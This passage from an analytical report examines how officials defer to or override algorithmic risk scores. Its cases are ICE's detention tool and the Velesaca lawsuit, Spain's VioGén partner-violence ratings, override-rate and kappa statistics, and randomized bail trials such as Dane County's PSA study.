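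The study has limits, some of which Hausman states. ICE's data left out demographic information, so he could not examine whether the change affected some nationalities or races more than others. ICE also changed the flight-risk scores at the same time, and he could not separate their effect from that of the missing recommendation. ICE cut referrals to supervisors by two thirds as well, so the 5-point fall is the combined effect of these changes. If managers had also told officers that week to release fewer people, the method would have counted the effect of that instruction as an effect of the software.

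The officers may have deferred to the algorithm because they trusted it, or because they read its new settings as a sign of what their managers wanted. Hausman suggests that they followed it so closely because they lack independence, since ICE officers answer to supervisors in a way that judges do not. The reason affects the remedy. Training officers about the weaknesses of algorithms will not help if they already understand those weaknesses and are following orders.

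A fall in releases from 10 to 5 percent raises the share of people detained only from about 90 to 95 percent. That is too small an increase to support Above the Law's claim that the software change caused detentions to triple in 2017. Most of a rise that large would have to come from ICE arresting more people, or different ones.

### What happened to low-risk people in New York

Records from one office give a less clear picture. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) obtained the office's RCA records for January 2013 to September 2019 through a freedom of information request. In a sworn statement for a lawsuit, *Declaration of David Hausman*, Hausman (2020) analyzed 20,433 decisions. The table covers people whom the tool rated low for both flight and danger. He reports 2017 as a single year, but we can split it at the change by subtracting his totals for the later period.

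| Period | Low-risk cases | Tool recommended release | Released | Bond set | Detained without bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 (from January 7) | 151 | 56 | 62 | 23 | 66 (44%) |
| 2014 | 331 | 234 | 179 | 36 | 116 (35%) |
| 2015 | 124 | 79 | 29 | 1 | 94 (76%) |
| 2016 | 113 | 82 | 47 | 0 | 66 (58%) |
| January 1 to June 5, 2017 | 155 | 148 | 31 | 1 | 123 (79%) |
| June 6 to December 31, 2017 | 89 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 85 (96%) |
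| 2018 | 163 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 158 (97%) |
| 2019 (to September 30) | 70 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 67 (96%) |

In the five months before the change, the tool recommended release for 148 of 155 low-risk people, and ICE released 31. Even if all 31 had release recommendations, officers and supervisors rejected 117 of the 148, or 79 percent. The New York office had largely stopped following these recommendations before ICE removed them. The removal still seems to have had an effect, because the share detained rose again, from 79 to 96 percent. It also hid officers' disagreement with the tool. A low-risk detainee's record would typically have shown a release recommendation in May 2017, but could not have shown one in July.

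The declaration also states that the change in recommendations "precipitated" the change in decisions. The yearly figures for all New York cases do not fit that account very well. ICE detained 60 percent of people without bond in 2014 and 92 percent in 2015, two years before it removed the release recommendation. The loss of the bond recommendation in February 2015 could explain why bonds almost disappeared, but outright releases also fell, from 1,025 to 116, while the tool could still recommend them. Something else must have changed in 2015, perhaps the new scoring rules that Evans and Koulish date to that February, or the office's own policy. Hausman's later study is better evidence of causation because it compares cases close to the date of the change.

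The early figures also show that near-total deference was not inevitable. Officers in the same hierarchy, using the same tool, once overrode it fairly often to be more lenient. In 2013 the tool recommended detention for 95 of the low-risk people, but ICE detained only 66 without bond, so at least 29 of those recommendations ended in bond or release.

By 2018 the tool recommended detention for only 19 of the 163 low-risk people in New York and referred the other 144 to a supervisor. Referrals fell nationally, but in New York low-risk people whom the tool would earlier have recommended for release now went to supervisors. ICE released 5 of the 163, so supervisors released at most 5 of the 144 people referred to them. ICE's assurance that a human decides was accurate in these cases. Almost all of the 144 stayed in detention, but a count of overrides would have been zero because the tool had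 made no recommendation for supervisors to override.

The totals for the whole office should be read with some caution because they include people in mandatory detention, whom officers had no power to release. ICE detained 3,242 people in New York without bond in 2018, but marked only 1,854 of them as outside the mandatory category. An auditor measuring how often officials depart from a recommendation should first remove the cases in which the law did not let them do so.

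### Velesaca v. Decker

The NYCLU and the Bronx Defenders, a public defense organization, cited these figures in a lawsuit they filed in February 2020. Their first plaintiff was Jose Velesaca, who came from Ecuador and lived in New York with his family. ICE had arrested him on January 30 and detained him without bond. The organizations argued that ICE's New York office had an unannounced "No-Release Policy" that prevented officers from making the individual decisions the law requires.

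Velesaca's case shows why the lawyers needed data on thousands of people. He had two convictions for driving while intoxicated, and an immigration judge refused him bond in March because of them. An officer who considered his file carefully could well have detained him, so nobody could tell from the file alone whether an officer had given it that consideration.

ICE denied having a no-release policy and did not argue that such a policy would be lawful. Its lawyers told the court that a supervisory officer "makes the final discretionary determination after using a computerized risk assessment tool". William Joyce, the deputy director of the New York office, swore that officers considered each person's circumstances. He added that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in fiscal year 2019 involved people with a conviction or pending charges.

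Judge Alvin Hellerstein (2020), in *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, wrote that neither of two changes ICE had noted explained why refusals of release had "skyrocketed": the tool was referring more decisions to supervisors, and officers were departing from it more often. On criminal records, he noted that ICE had not claimed that the people it arrested changed markedly around 2017, and that other evidence showed a rise in arrests of people with no criminal background. He concluded that ICE "cannot credibly dispute that which its own data strongly shows".

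Two of his choices are useful to anyone assessing another system. First, he asked whether officers were exercising discretion at all, rather than what part the software had played, and treated the change to the tool as one piece of evidence among several. Second, he accepted that a court can infer a policy from what an agency does, even when the agency has never written it down and denies that it exists. One of his precedents was a 1994 case about the Federal Communications Commission's supposedly flexible schedule of fines. The commission had applied the schedule in over 300 cases and claimed to have departed from it in only 8, or under 3 percent. In another case there were 4 exceptions in 100.

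The lawsuit's complaint alleged that immigration judges, after a full hearing, granted bond to about 40 percent of the people ICE had detained. After June 5, 2017, ICE's New York office released or set bond for under 2 percent. The ruling did not rely on this comparison. The groups differ, and by the time of a hearing a detainee may have found a lawyer and gathered documents. Still, the gap is hard to reconcile with the claim that individual circumstances explained ICE's refusals.

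Hellerstein's ruling was preliminary, based on a finding that the plaintiffs were likely to win. He ordered the New York office not to apply any release practice "more stringent or more onerous" than those it used before June 6, 2017. The order did not mention the tool. The date gave ICE a generous baseline, because the office had detained 79 percent of low-risk people without bond in the preceding five months.

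### From settlement to breach

ICE asked the judge to modify the order. He refused in May 2020, gave the agency until June 5 to decide or reconsider the affected cases, and required weekly progress reports. ICE appealed and then withdrew the appeal. In December the plaintiffs asked the court to enforce the order, and the parties spent much of 2021 in settlement talks, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*.

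The parties settled in March 2022. Under NYCLU's *Stipulation and Order of Dismissal and Settlement* (2022), the New York office agreed to make an individualized initial decision for people it arrests under the discretionary detention law, with exceptions for some children and former unaccompanied minors. Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022) reports that, for about three years, officers had to consider several factors, including disability and whether the person could afford a bond.

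In March 2025 the plaintiffs' lawyers went back to court, saying that the office had released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025, a detention rate of 99.8 percent, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025). Most of that period fell under the Biden administration. Hellerstein agreed that ICE was violating the settlement and ordered it to comply, Newsday reported. He also kept ICE under monitoring until its agents comply, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law and Enforce New Yorkers’*, the plaintiffs' account of the order.

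The settlement required officers to consider certain factors, but an officer could consider all of them and still detain everyone, so each file might look adequate on its own. The plaintiffs could show a breach because they had the office's results across many cases. This would have been much harder if ICE had stopped recording or disclosing those results.

Hysen's post shows that the tool was issuing recommendations in December 2024. In May 2026, *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) still used the removal of the release option as a leading example of policy made through software. An outsider cannot learn from either account which outcomes the tool can recommend today. Anyone assessing it in 2026 should ask ICE for the current list of possible recommendations, the date of each change to that list and the number of cases that received each recommendation.

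### Reasons and records in other systems

An agency can also discourage departures by making them more work, without removing an option. The UK Home Office's IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases) tool recommends cases and actions to immigration caseworkers. Officials must explain in writing when they reject a recommendation, but not when they accept one, according to documents the Guardian reported on in November 2024. The campaign group Privacy International had obtained them through freedom of information. The Home Office described IPIC as a rules-based workflow tool and said that a caseworker reviews every recommendation on its individual merits.

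Both accounts can be correct, since a caseworker may review a recommendation and then accept it to avoid writing an explanation. The requirement to explain departures, like the one for Virginia's sentencing judges, helps managers find errors in the tool and catch arbitrary decisions by staff. But caseworkers who accept a recommendation don't have to explain why, so a reviewer can't tell from those cases whether they read the file. The requirement alone does not show that caseworkers accept recommendations without reading the file. Testing that would require knowing how often they reject recommendations and whether that rate changes when the writing requirement does.

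The US Social Security Administration has gone further in letting software shape the record. Its disability examiners must use a program called eCAT, which takes them through a five-step legal test and then generates the official explanation of the decision. The program raises the same problem as a risk score, though it isn't one. Talbert describes how the agency reconfigured eCAT so that examiners could not inadvertently use one particular rule to direct a decision. The agency did not amend the regulation that contains the rule.

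The change may have prevented mistakes. But a judge who later reviews a claim reads the explanation that the program produced, and if the program blocked a line of reasoning, the explanation won't show that it was ever open to the examiner. Similarly, the file of a low-risk person whom ICE detained in New York after June 2017 could accurately record the facts, a referral and a supervisor's decision without showing that the tool would have recommended release a month earlier. To learn that, a reviewer would also need the software's change history.

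## Counting overrides, and what the count can and cannot show

An auditor who knows which recommendations a tool could make, and when, can count how often officials decided otherwise. Lenient and harsh recommendations need separate override rates.

Before calculating an override rate, the auditor has to leave out cases where the law dictated the outcome or the tool recommended nothing. If a supervisor can reverse an officer's override, the auditor needs to count the two decisions separately, because the final decision will match the tool's recommendation even though the officer rejected it. If the tool has more than two levels, the auditor should record how far officials moved a rating as well as how often. A rate that covers several versions of the software may not describe any of them.

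The count misses overrides that officials make by changing their answers. Officials often enter the facts themselves, so an official who thinks a rating is too low can go back and change a doubtful "no" to a "yes". The software then gives the rating the official wanted, and the record shows agreement. To detect this, an auditor needs a log of the answers that officials changed before accepting the result.

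### Published override rates

Few agencies seem to publish override rates, and fewer still separate them by direction. Judges in one US city overrode 12 percent of release recommendations and 54 percent of detention recommendations, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (NBER, 2024). For Spain's police tool for partner violence, *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja* (González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas, 2018) gives only a combined figure of about 95 percent agreement between officers and the tool.

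Two other European override rates are widely cited. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centers used a computer questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which largely determined what help they could get. Staff could change the profile but reportedly did so in fewer than 1 case in 100. Prison staff in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate risks such as violent reoffending, and they reportedly depart from its rating in about 3 percent of cases. Neither figure is broken down by direction, and both are second-hand, so they need to be checked against the agencies' own records before anyone relies on them.

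| Place and years | Who decides | Override rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US city, pretrial release, October 2016 to March 2020 | Judges | 12% of release recommendations, 54% of detention recommendations | NBER |
| US immigration detention, before June 5, 2017 | ICE officers | Well over half of release recommendations, almost no detention recommendations | Hausman |
| New York immigration detention, low-risk people, January 1 to June 5, 2017 | ICE officers and supervisors | At least 79% of release recommendations | Hausman |
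| Spain, partner violence, figure from 2014 | Police officers | About 5%, both directions combined | González Álvarez and colleagues |
| Catalonia, prisons (RisCanvi) | Prison staff | About 3%, both directions combined | Widely quoted, unconfirmed |
| Poland, job centers, 2014 to 2019 | Job center staff | Under 1%, both directions combined | Widely quoted, unconfirmed |

These rates don't show which system's officials defer most. ICE's tool recommended detention far more often than release, so a combined override rate for ICE would have been low even though officers rejected most of the release recommendations. The European figures could hide a similar imbalance.

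### How Spain's VioGén works

Spain's Interior Ministry launched VioGén in July 2007 to estimate the risk that a man who has abused his partner or former partner will attack her again. Police use it throughout Spain except in Catalonia and the Basque Country. By January 2025 it had 31,352 police users, who had made more than 7.1 million assessments, according to the ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which sets out the current police protocol.

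When a woman reports abuse, an officer interviews her and can also question witnesses and the accused man and search police databases. The officer then fills in a yes-or-no questionnaire. The version in use in 2018 had 39 risk indicators in four groups, covering the history of violence, the aggressor, the woman's vulnerability and her own view of the danger. More recent press accounts report 35 questions. Some answers count more than others, but Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who has long been in charge of the tool, declined to disclose the formula to AlgorithmWatch for its article *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020).

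The formula assigns the case to one of five levels: negligible, low, medium, high or extreme. Each level comes with a minimum set of police measures. Under the 2018 rules, a woman at low risk got occasional phone calls and advice on protecting herself. At medium risk, police also made random patrols near her home and workplace. A woman at extreme risk gets protection around the clock. The level also set the deadline for the next assessment, which was 60 days at low risk, 30 at medium, 7 at high and 72 hours at extreme. Because the level determines the minimum measures, an officer's most important choice is whether to accept it. Lowering the level takes protection away from the woman.

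At the end of the form, the software lists the officer's answers and asks whether they agree with the automatic result. An officer who disagrees selects another level and gives reasons. González Álvarez and colleagues, whose book the ministry published, argue that the estimate therefore doesn't rest on a machine alone. They also say the automatic formula is meant to reduce the subjectivity of the tens of thousands of people who use the system. The ministry wants officers to change the result when they know something the form misses, but if they did so very often, ratings would again depend on who was on duty.

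### An override that went down

Accounts differ on which way officers can move a rating. AlgorithmWatch mentions only that they can raise it. González Álvarez and colleagues write that officers may assign the level they consider most appropriate, with no limit on direction. A court judgment confirms that officers have lowered a rating at least once.

The Audiencia Nacional, a Spanish court with national jurisdiction, issued the judgment on September 30, 2020. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes the case in *Actuaciones del Cuerpo Nacional de Policía en violencia de género*. A woman reported her husband to the Guardia Civil, one of Spain's national police forces, and asked for a protection order. The algorithm rated her risk as low, but the officers entered it as negligible without making further inquiries. The judge cited that rating among her reasons for refusing the order, and the husband killed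 the woman a month later. The Audiencia Nacional held the Interior Ministry responsible for failing to protect her properly.

The officers had also omitted from the form that the husband had a record of partner violence, that the children had seen the attack, and that the woman said he had abused her sexually. Del Pozo Pérez writes that including these facts would have produced a much more serious rating. The omissions had therefore already made the algorithm's rating of "low" too low, and the officers then reduced it further. A count of overrides would include this case as an example of officers using their own judgment.

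A 2024 New York Times investigation, republished by The Star, describes what appears to be the same killing. It reported that VioGén had rated the risk to Stefany González Escarraman, 26, as negligible. If this is the same case, the software had rated her risk one level higher and the officers chose "negligible" themselves. The rating in a file may come from the algorithm or from an officer, so records need to include both the algorithm's rating and the officer's.

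### Where the 95 percent comes from

González Álvarez and colleagues attribute the 5 percent override rate to a 2014 work by Zurita, and the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* also dates it to a 2014 study. The Times attributed the same figure to officials in 2024, but by then the ministry had replaced the questionnaire more than once. In March 2019 it also added a second calculation that estimates the risk of a lethal attack and can raise the risk level automatically. López Ossorio told AlgorithmWatch that after this change the number of extreme ratings rose and the number of high ratings almost doubled. Officers may now have fewer reasons to raise a rating and more reasons to lower one, so the current override rate could be above or below 5 percent.

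The figure also combines changes that raise a rating with changes that lower it. In 2024, about 83 percent of active cases had a rating that meant little risk. Suppose that out of 1,000 assessments, the software rates 830 as negligible or low and 170 as medium or higher, and officers change 50. If all 50 changes raise a lower rating, officers override 6 percent of the lower ratings and none of the higher ones. If all 50 reduce a higher rating, they override 29 percent of the higher ratings and none of the lower ones. Agreement is 95 percent in both cases, but in the second, police are withdrawing protection from nearly a third of the women rated at medium risk or higher.

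Eticas' *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022), an outside audit done with a foundation for survivors of domestic violence, reports that the score stays unchanged 95 percent of the time and treats this as evidence that officers delegate their judgment to the system. It later reports that 95 percent of officers chose not to change the score, which is a different claim. If overrides are spread evenly, every officer rejects 1 rating in 20. If a few officers account for most of them, many others may never have rejected one. The combined figure is consistent with both, so telling them apart requires a breakdown by officer.

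Eticas could not make that breakdown because it did not have VioGén's data. It had offered the ministry a free, confidential internal audit, but the ministry did not accept. The records should exist, since the software prompts officers for their reasons when they disagree with it. If the 5 percent rate held across all 7.1 million assessments, the ministry has about 356,000 overrides to study.

### The review of 98 killings

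Lobna Hemid went to the police near Madrid in January 2022, after her husband beat her with a piece of a wooden shoe rack. VioGén rated her risk as low and the police accepted the rating. Seven weeks later, her husband stabbed her to death.

The Times examined reports that a Spanish judicial agency had released between 2010 and 2022. The reports gave the risk scores of 98 women whose partners or former partners later killed them, and 55 had been rated negligible or low risk. According to the article in The Star, at least 247 women had been killed this way since 2007 after a VioGén assessment, but the ministry declined to disclose their scores.

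The 55 deaths are serious failures of protection, but the scores can still carry information. If ratings were unrelated to the danger of being killed, and 83 percent of women were rated as facing little risk, about 81 of the 98 women killed would have had that rating, well above the actual 55. This comparison is rough, because the 83 percent describes active cases in 2024 and the killings happened over many earlier years. Police also gave more protection to women with higher ratings, which probably prevented some deaths in that group and made the ratings look less accurate than they were.

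The ministry objected that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment and that a different partner committed others. It also argued that homicide is too rare to predict accurately, since about 0.03 percent of the 814,000 women who had reported abuse were later killed. In 2017, López Ossorio's team measured how well the tool predicted repeat violence in general. They used the AUC, the probability that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with new violence than to one without. VioGén scored between 0.658 and 0.8, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. That accuracy is useful but leaves many errors for officers to catch.

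The ministry also credits VioGén with helping to reduce violence, and government figures show that repeat attacks fell from 40 percent of cases to about 15 percent after 2007. VioGén came with patrols, follow-up calls and a shared national database, so the fall alone can't show how much the score contributed.

Neither the killings nor the fall in repeat attacks shows whether officers defer to the score. Hemid was tired during her interview and wanted to go home, and her neighbors told the Times that police had not interviewed them. An officer without the software might have reached the same conclusion from so little information. To identify deference, a reviewer would have to find cases where the file contained clear signs of danger that the score did not reflect, then check whether the officer raised the rating. Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC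 that nobody has systematically studied how VioGén influences the police or the courts.

Judges' departures from VioGén ratings need to be counted separately, because judges also receive the ratings when they decide on protection orders. María del Carmen Gutiérrez, a judge in Málaga, told the BBC that she sometimes grants an order to a woman rated at negligible or low risk and sometimes finds no danger in a medium-risk or high-risk case, but this is one judge's account of her own practice. Del Pozo Pérez considers the police rating absolutely decisive for the judge in the case that reached the Audiencia Nacional, so officers' overrides can affect judges' decisions as well as police patrols.

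### Changes to VioGén in 2025 and 2026

The ministry announced a new version, VioGén-2, in January 2025, and its new protocol took effect on June 30. The BBC reported in 2025 that the ministry would soon abolish the negligible level, and El Español's *VioGén 2.0, el nuevo sistema del Gobierno que 'blinda' a víctimas* (2026) lists only the other four. Officers lowered a "low" rating in the Audiencia Nacional case, but they can't do that without a negligible level. The override rate could therefore fall even if no officer became more deferential.

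In January 2026, officials announced a deeper revision of the risk indicators. El País' *El sistema Viogén ampliará sus indicadores de riesgo* (2026) reports plans to add digital violence, attempted strangulation, attacks during pregnancy and threats to kill the couple's children, and to drop indicators that no longer have statistical value. The announcement coincided with the killing of a 33-year-old woman in Alhaurín el Grande, near Málaga. La Voz de Galicia's *Bajo la lupa el sistema de protección VioGén* (2026) reports that she too had a low-risk rating.

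A team at Miguel Hernández University in Elche is checking how well the existing questions predict violence and testing whether AI techniques improve the results. Its director, Fernando Miró, told El Español that the ministry rules out letting an algorithm decide by itself. Advisory scores usually come with this assurance, and a current count of overrides would be a first step toward testing it. The revised protocol was still in preparation as of December 2026, and *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (Borraz, 2026) reports that the next government will have to introduce it. That gives the ministry time to publish separate rates of upward and downward overrides for the current version before the questions change again.

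### Agreement by chance

Even a current, well-designed count cannot show why officials and tools agree, since they can do so without either affecting the other. Some of this agreement happens by chance. Suppose a tool recommends detention in 90 percent of cases, and officials who never see its recommendations detain 95 percent of people. If the two sets of decisions are unrelated, they will agree on detention in 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5 percent of cases and on release in 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5 percent, for a total of 86 percent.

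Cohen's kappa is a common statistic that corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond what chance would produce and divides it by the most that would have been possible:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. If observed agreement in this example is 95 percent, kappa is (0.95 − 0.86) ÷ (1 − 0.86) = 0.09 ÷ 0.14, or about 0.64. That is still a fairly strong match, but much less striking than 95 percent.

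Override rates are more informative than kappa here. Out of 1,000 people, the tool recommends detaining 900, and officials detain 950. Officials can reach 95 percent agreement with the tool only by detaining all 900 and 50 of the 100 people it would release. They therefore override none of the recommendations to detain and half of the recommendations to release. An agency could truthfully report 95 percent agreement and omit both override rates.

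For a scale like VioGén's, an auditor should use a weighted version of kappa, which counts a change from extreme to negligible as a bigger disagreement than one from extreme to high. Calculating either version for VioGén requires the number of cases at each level before and after officers' changes, which the 95 percent figure alone doesn't provide.

### Judges who already follow rules

Kappa corrects for agreement that comes from chance, but not for agreement that comes from officials and the tool using the same facts. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that agreement from shared facts could be common. The study covered 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, who chose between releasing people on a personal bond, with no money up front, and requiring a secured bond. It tested whether a short set of rules could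 reproduce each magistrate's own decisions, and did not test a risk tool.

The researchers used decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple questions, such as whether the defendant is under 25 or has an earlier warrant. For each magistrate, they found all the small trees that fit the decisions about as well as the best one. They then removed the cases that every such tree got wrong, about 18 percent of the total, and built a new tree from the rest. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the new tree matched at least 85 percent of the remaining decisions.

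The magistrates also relied on facts that risk tools tend to use. All 21 considered age important, 19 the number of warrants, and 15 a new charge while on pretrial release. Kentucky's 2011 form gave the most weight to a new charge while another case was pending. A magistrate who always treats such charges as a reason for a secured bond would often agree with a tool like Kentucky's without having seen it.

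The 85 percent figure overstates how predictable the magistrates were, because the researchers had already removed the cases that didn't fit. A tree that matches 85 percent of the remaining cases and none of the removed ones matches only about 70 percent of the full set. Simple accuracy can also overstate how well a model predicts here, because magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5 percent of cases. Always predicting refusal would have been right that often without using any facts about the defendant. The researchers therefore also reported balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for refusals and the accuracy for grants. Always predicting refusal would score only 50 percent on that measure.

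The researchers examined 100 of the removed cases by hand and attributed them all to noise in the data. Some involved errors on forms, but in others the magistrate knew about charges in another county or had heard details at the hearing, such as how severe an assault was. Treating this second group as noise makes sense in a study of rules, but these cases are especially relevant to whether an official considers the individual case, because the magistrate used information that a score based on the same records would have missed.

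The study also suggests a way to spot influence. When Manchanda and colleagues matched similar cases, magistrates reached the same outcome as in their own earlier cases 76 percent of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55 percent of the time. One tool could not closely match all of these magistrates unless they changed how they decided. If officials who used to disagree with each other all begin to agree with a new score, it has probably influenced them. A new supervisor or policy change could have the same effect, so the auditor should rule those out first.

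### The same agreement with the score hidden

The most direct way to tell whether a recommendation influenced officials or they merely agreed with it is to look at similar cases in which they could not see the recommendation. In an invented example, a tool assesses two comparable groups of 1,000 people each. It recommends release for 800 and detention for 200 in each group, but officials see the recommendations for only one group.

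| | Recommendation shown | Recommendation hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Released, of the 800 recommended for release | 720 | 712 |
| Detained, of the 200 recommended for detention | 120 | 112 |
| Agreement rate | 84% | 82.4% |
| Override rate, release recommendations | 10% | 11% |
| Override rate, detention recommendations | 40% | 44% |
| Kappa | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Total detained | 200 | 200 |

Officials who saw the tool's recommendations matched them in 84 percent of cases, only 1.6 percentage points more than the 82.4 percent among officials who couldn't see them. That is a difference of 16 cases in 1,000. An auditor who saw only the first column might therefore greatly overestimate the tool's influence. Kappa doesn't solve the problem, since it was already 0.45 when the tool could not have influenced anyone.

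Even the comparison between the columns gives only the net effect. The same number of people were detained in both groups, although the score led officials to detain more of the people it rated high risk and fewer of the others. Some officials may also have reacted against the score while others moved toward it, and those changes would partly cancel out. The 1.6 points is therefore the minimum share of decisions that changed.

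### Why frequent overrides don't prove independence

A high override rate can also mislead, because an official can reject a recommendation and still be influenced by it. Imagine a Spanish officer who would have rated a woman's risk as medium after interviewing her. The software shows "negligible", which the officer thinks is clearly wrong and raises to "low". The record shows an override in the woman's favor, with written reasons. But her rating is still one level lower than the officer would have given without the software, so she gets phone calls instead of patrols.

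A recommendation can influence a judge's decision even when the judge overrides it, especially when the judge sets money bail. Suppose a judge would have set bail at $10,000 but sets it at $2,000 after seeing a recommendation for release without bail. The decision counts as an override, even though the recommendation lowered the amount. If the judge does this in every case, the override rate is 100 percent even though the tool has influenced every decision. An auditor can detect this influence only by comparing the amounts that judges set with and without the recommendation, because $2,000 and $10,000 both count as overrides.

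The same is true of simple choices between release and detention. The US judges who overrode 54 percent of detention recommendations may still have been influenced by the tool. If they would have released 80 percent of those defendants without it, its recommendations led them to detain about a quarter of the group. ICE officers rejected most of their tool's release recommendations, yet the release rate fell by about half when the agency removed those recommendations and made other changes to the software.

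## Testing whether the score changes decisions: trials and natural experiments in courts

Researchers measure a score's influence by comparing decisions made with it to decisions in similar cases where officials lacked the score or the recommendation. How convincing the comparison is depends on why some officials had the score and others didn't. In the most convincing studies, chance determined who had it.

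### A randomized trial in Dane County

When police arrest someone in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides at a first hearing whether to release the person on a signature bond (a signed promise to return to court) or require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool used in more than 40 US counties, uses the person's age and criminal history to rate their risk of missing court and their risk of committing a new crime, each on a scale from 1 to 6. It also gives a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent crime. A fixed formula combines the scores and flag with other information to recommend either a signature bond or cash bail.

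Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe what they believe is the first real-world randomized trial of such a tool in criminal courts. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and court staff calculated the PSA for all of them. The judge got a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them only if the case number ended in an even digit. Prosecutors could not see the pending numbers, so they could not steer a case into either group. In both groups the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes added details about the person's job or family.

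Because the last digit of a case number has nothing to do with the defendant, the two groups should differ only by chance. The researchers also have to assume that one case doesn't affect the next. This assumption is the design's main weakness, since a judge who sees the PSA in half of all cases may learn what drives its recommendations and apply the same reasoning to the other half. The tool's influence would then look smaller than it is. Imai and colleagues kept only each person's first case and report evidence that supports the assumption, but a change in a judge's thinking over many months would be hard to detect.

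The published results are interim. They cover 1,891 cases from the first year of the trial, with twelve months of follow-up.

| | PSA withheld (943 cases) | PSA shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 705 (74.8%) | 705 (74.4%) |
| Cash bail up to $1,000 | 132 (14.0%) | 130 (13.7%) |
| Cash bail over $1,000 | 106 (11.2%) | 113 (11.9%) |

The judge gave 705 signature bonds in each group. Imai and colleagues concluded that the PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. That is correct about how harsh the decisions were on average, but it doesn't mean the judge ignored the tool.

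Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyzed a slightly updated version of the same data and compared each decision with the PSA's recommendation, including those the judge never saw. The judge went against the recommendation in slightly more than 30 percent of cases, usually to be more lenient. The judge agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when he or she had the printout. The standard error was 2.0 points, so the plausible range is from just under 2 points to more than 9.

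These two findings fit together if the printout made the judge follow the tool more often both when it recommended cash bail and when it recommended a signature bond. Random assignment should give both groups about the same mix of recommendations. If it did, the printout led the judge to add cash bail in a net 3 or so cases per 100 where the tool recommended it, and to drop it in nearly as many where the tool recommended a signature bond, so the total hardly changed even though different people got cash bail.

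Most of the roughly 70 percent agreement would have occurred without the printout. Even if the 70 percent figure covers only cases with a printout, agreement without one would still have been about 64 percent.

Averages can also hide opposite effects on different groups. Imai and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated as risky. Women received signature bonds in 84 percent of cases with the printout and 79 percent without it, but each group had only about 200 women, so a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

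### What a null result rules out

A finding of "no significant effect" can mean that the effect is tiny or that the study was too small to see it. To tell these apart, a reader needs to know the trial's statistical power, which is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if that effect is real. Researchers conventionally aim for an 80 percent chance, using a test that gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time. For a comparison of two percentages, the number of cases needed in each group is roughly:

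cases per group = 15.7 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the share of cases that usually have the outcome, and d is the true difference in that share between the groups, both written as decimals. In Dane County the judge gave signature bonds in about 75 percent of cases, so p × (1 − p) is 0.1875.

| True change in the share of signature bonds | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | About 290 |
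| 5.6 points | About 940 |
| 3 points | About 3,300 |
| 1.6 points | About 11,500 |
| 1 point | About 29,400 |

With about 945 cases in each group, the trial could reliably detect only a change of 5.6 points or more. Detecting an effect half that size would require four times as many cases. The number of cases needed also depends on the base rate. In the invented agreement example, where officials agreed with the tool about 83 percent of the time, detecting the 1.6-point difference would take about 8,600 cases per group.

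The share of signature bonds was 0.4 percentage points lower with the printout, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 3.5. This is good evidence that the PSA did not transform bail practice in Dane County. But it doesn't rule out a smaller effect on how harsh the judge was, because a shift of 3 points, or 30 people in every 1,000, would also fit the data.

An agency that claims its score has no influence should have to report this interval. A null result from a small pilot is weak support for the claim, and the agency can calculate in advance how many cases it needs.

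### Whether the tool made the judge more accurate

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked whether the PSA improved the judge's decisions. They counted two kinds of error: false negatives, where the judge gave a signature bond to someone who then committed a new crime, and false positives, where the judge imposed cash bail on someone who would not have committed a new crime on a signature bond.

Researchers can't count false positives directly because they can't see how a person given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. This is called the selective labels problem, and random assignment offers a way around it. Both groups should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If the judge gives signature bonds to one more such person per 100 in one group than in the other, then one fewer per 100 in that group must have received unnecessary cash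 bail. Researchers can therefore calculate the difference in false positives between the groups, but not the number in each.

Imai and colleagues published counts that allow a simple version of this calculation for new crime. Without the printout, 22.38 percent of all cases ended in a signature bond followed by a new crime, and 52.39 percent ended in a signature bond with no new crime. With the printout, the figures were 21.31 and 53.06 percent.

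change in wrong decisions = (21.31 − 22.38) − (53.06 − 52.39) = −1.07 − 0.67 = −1.74 points

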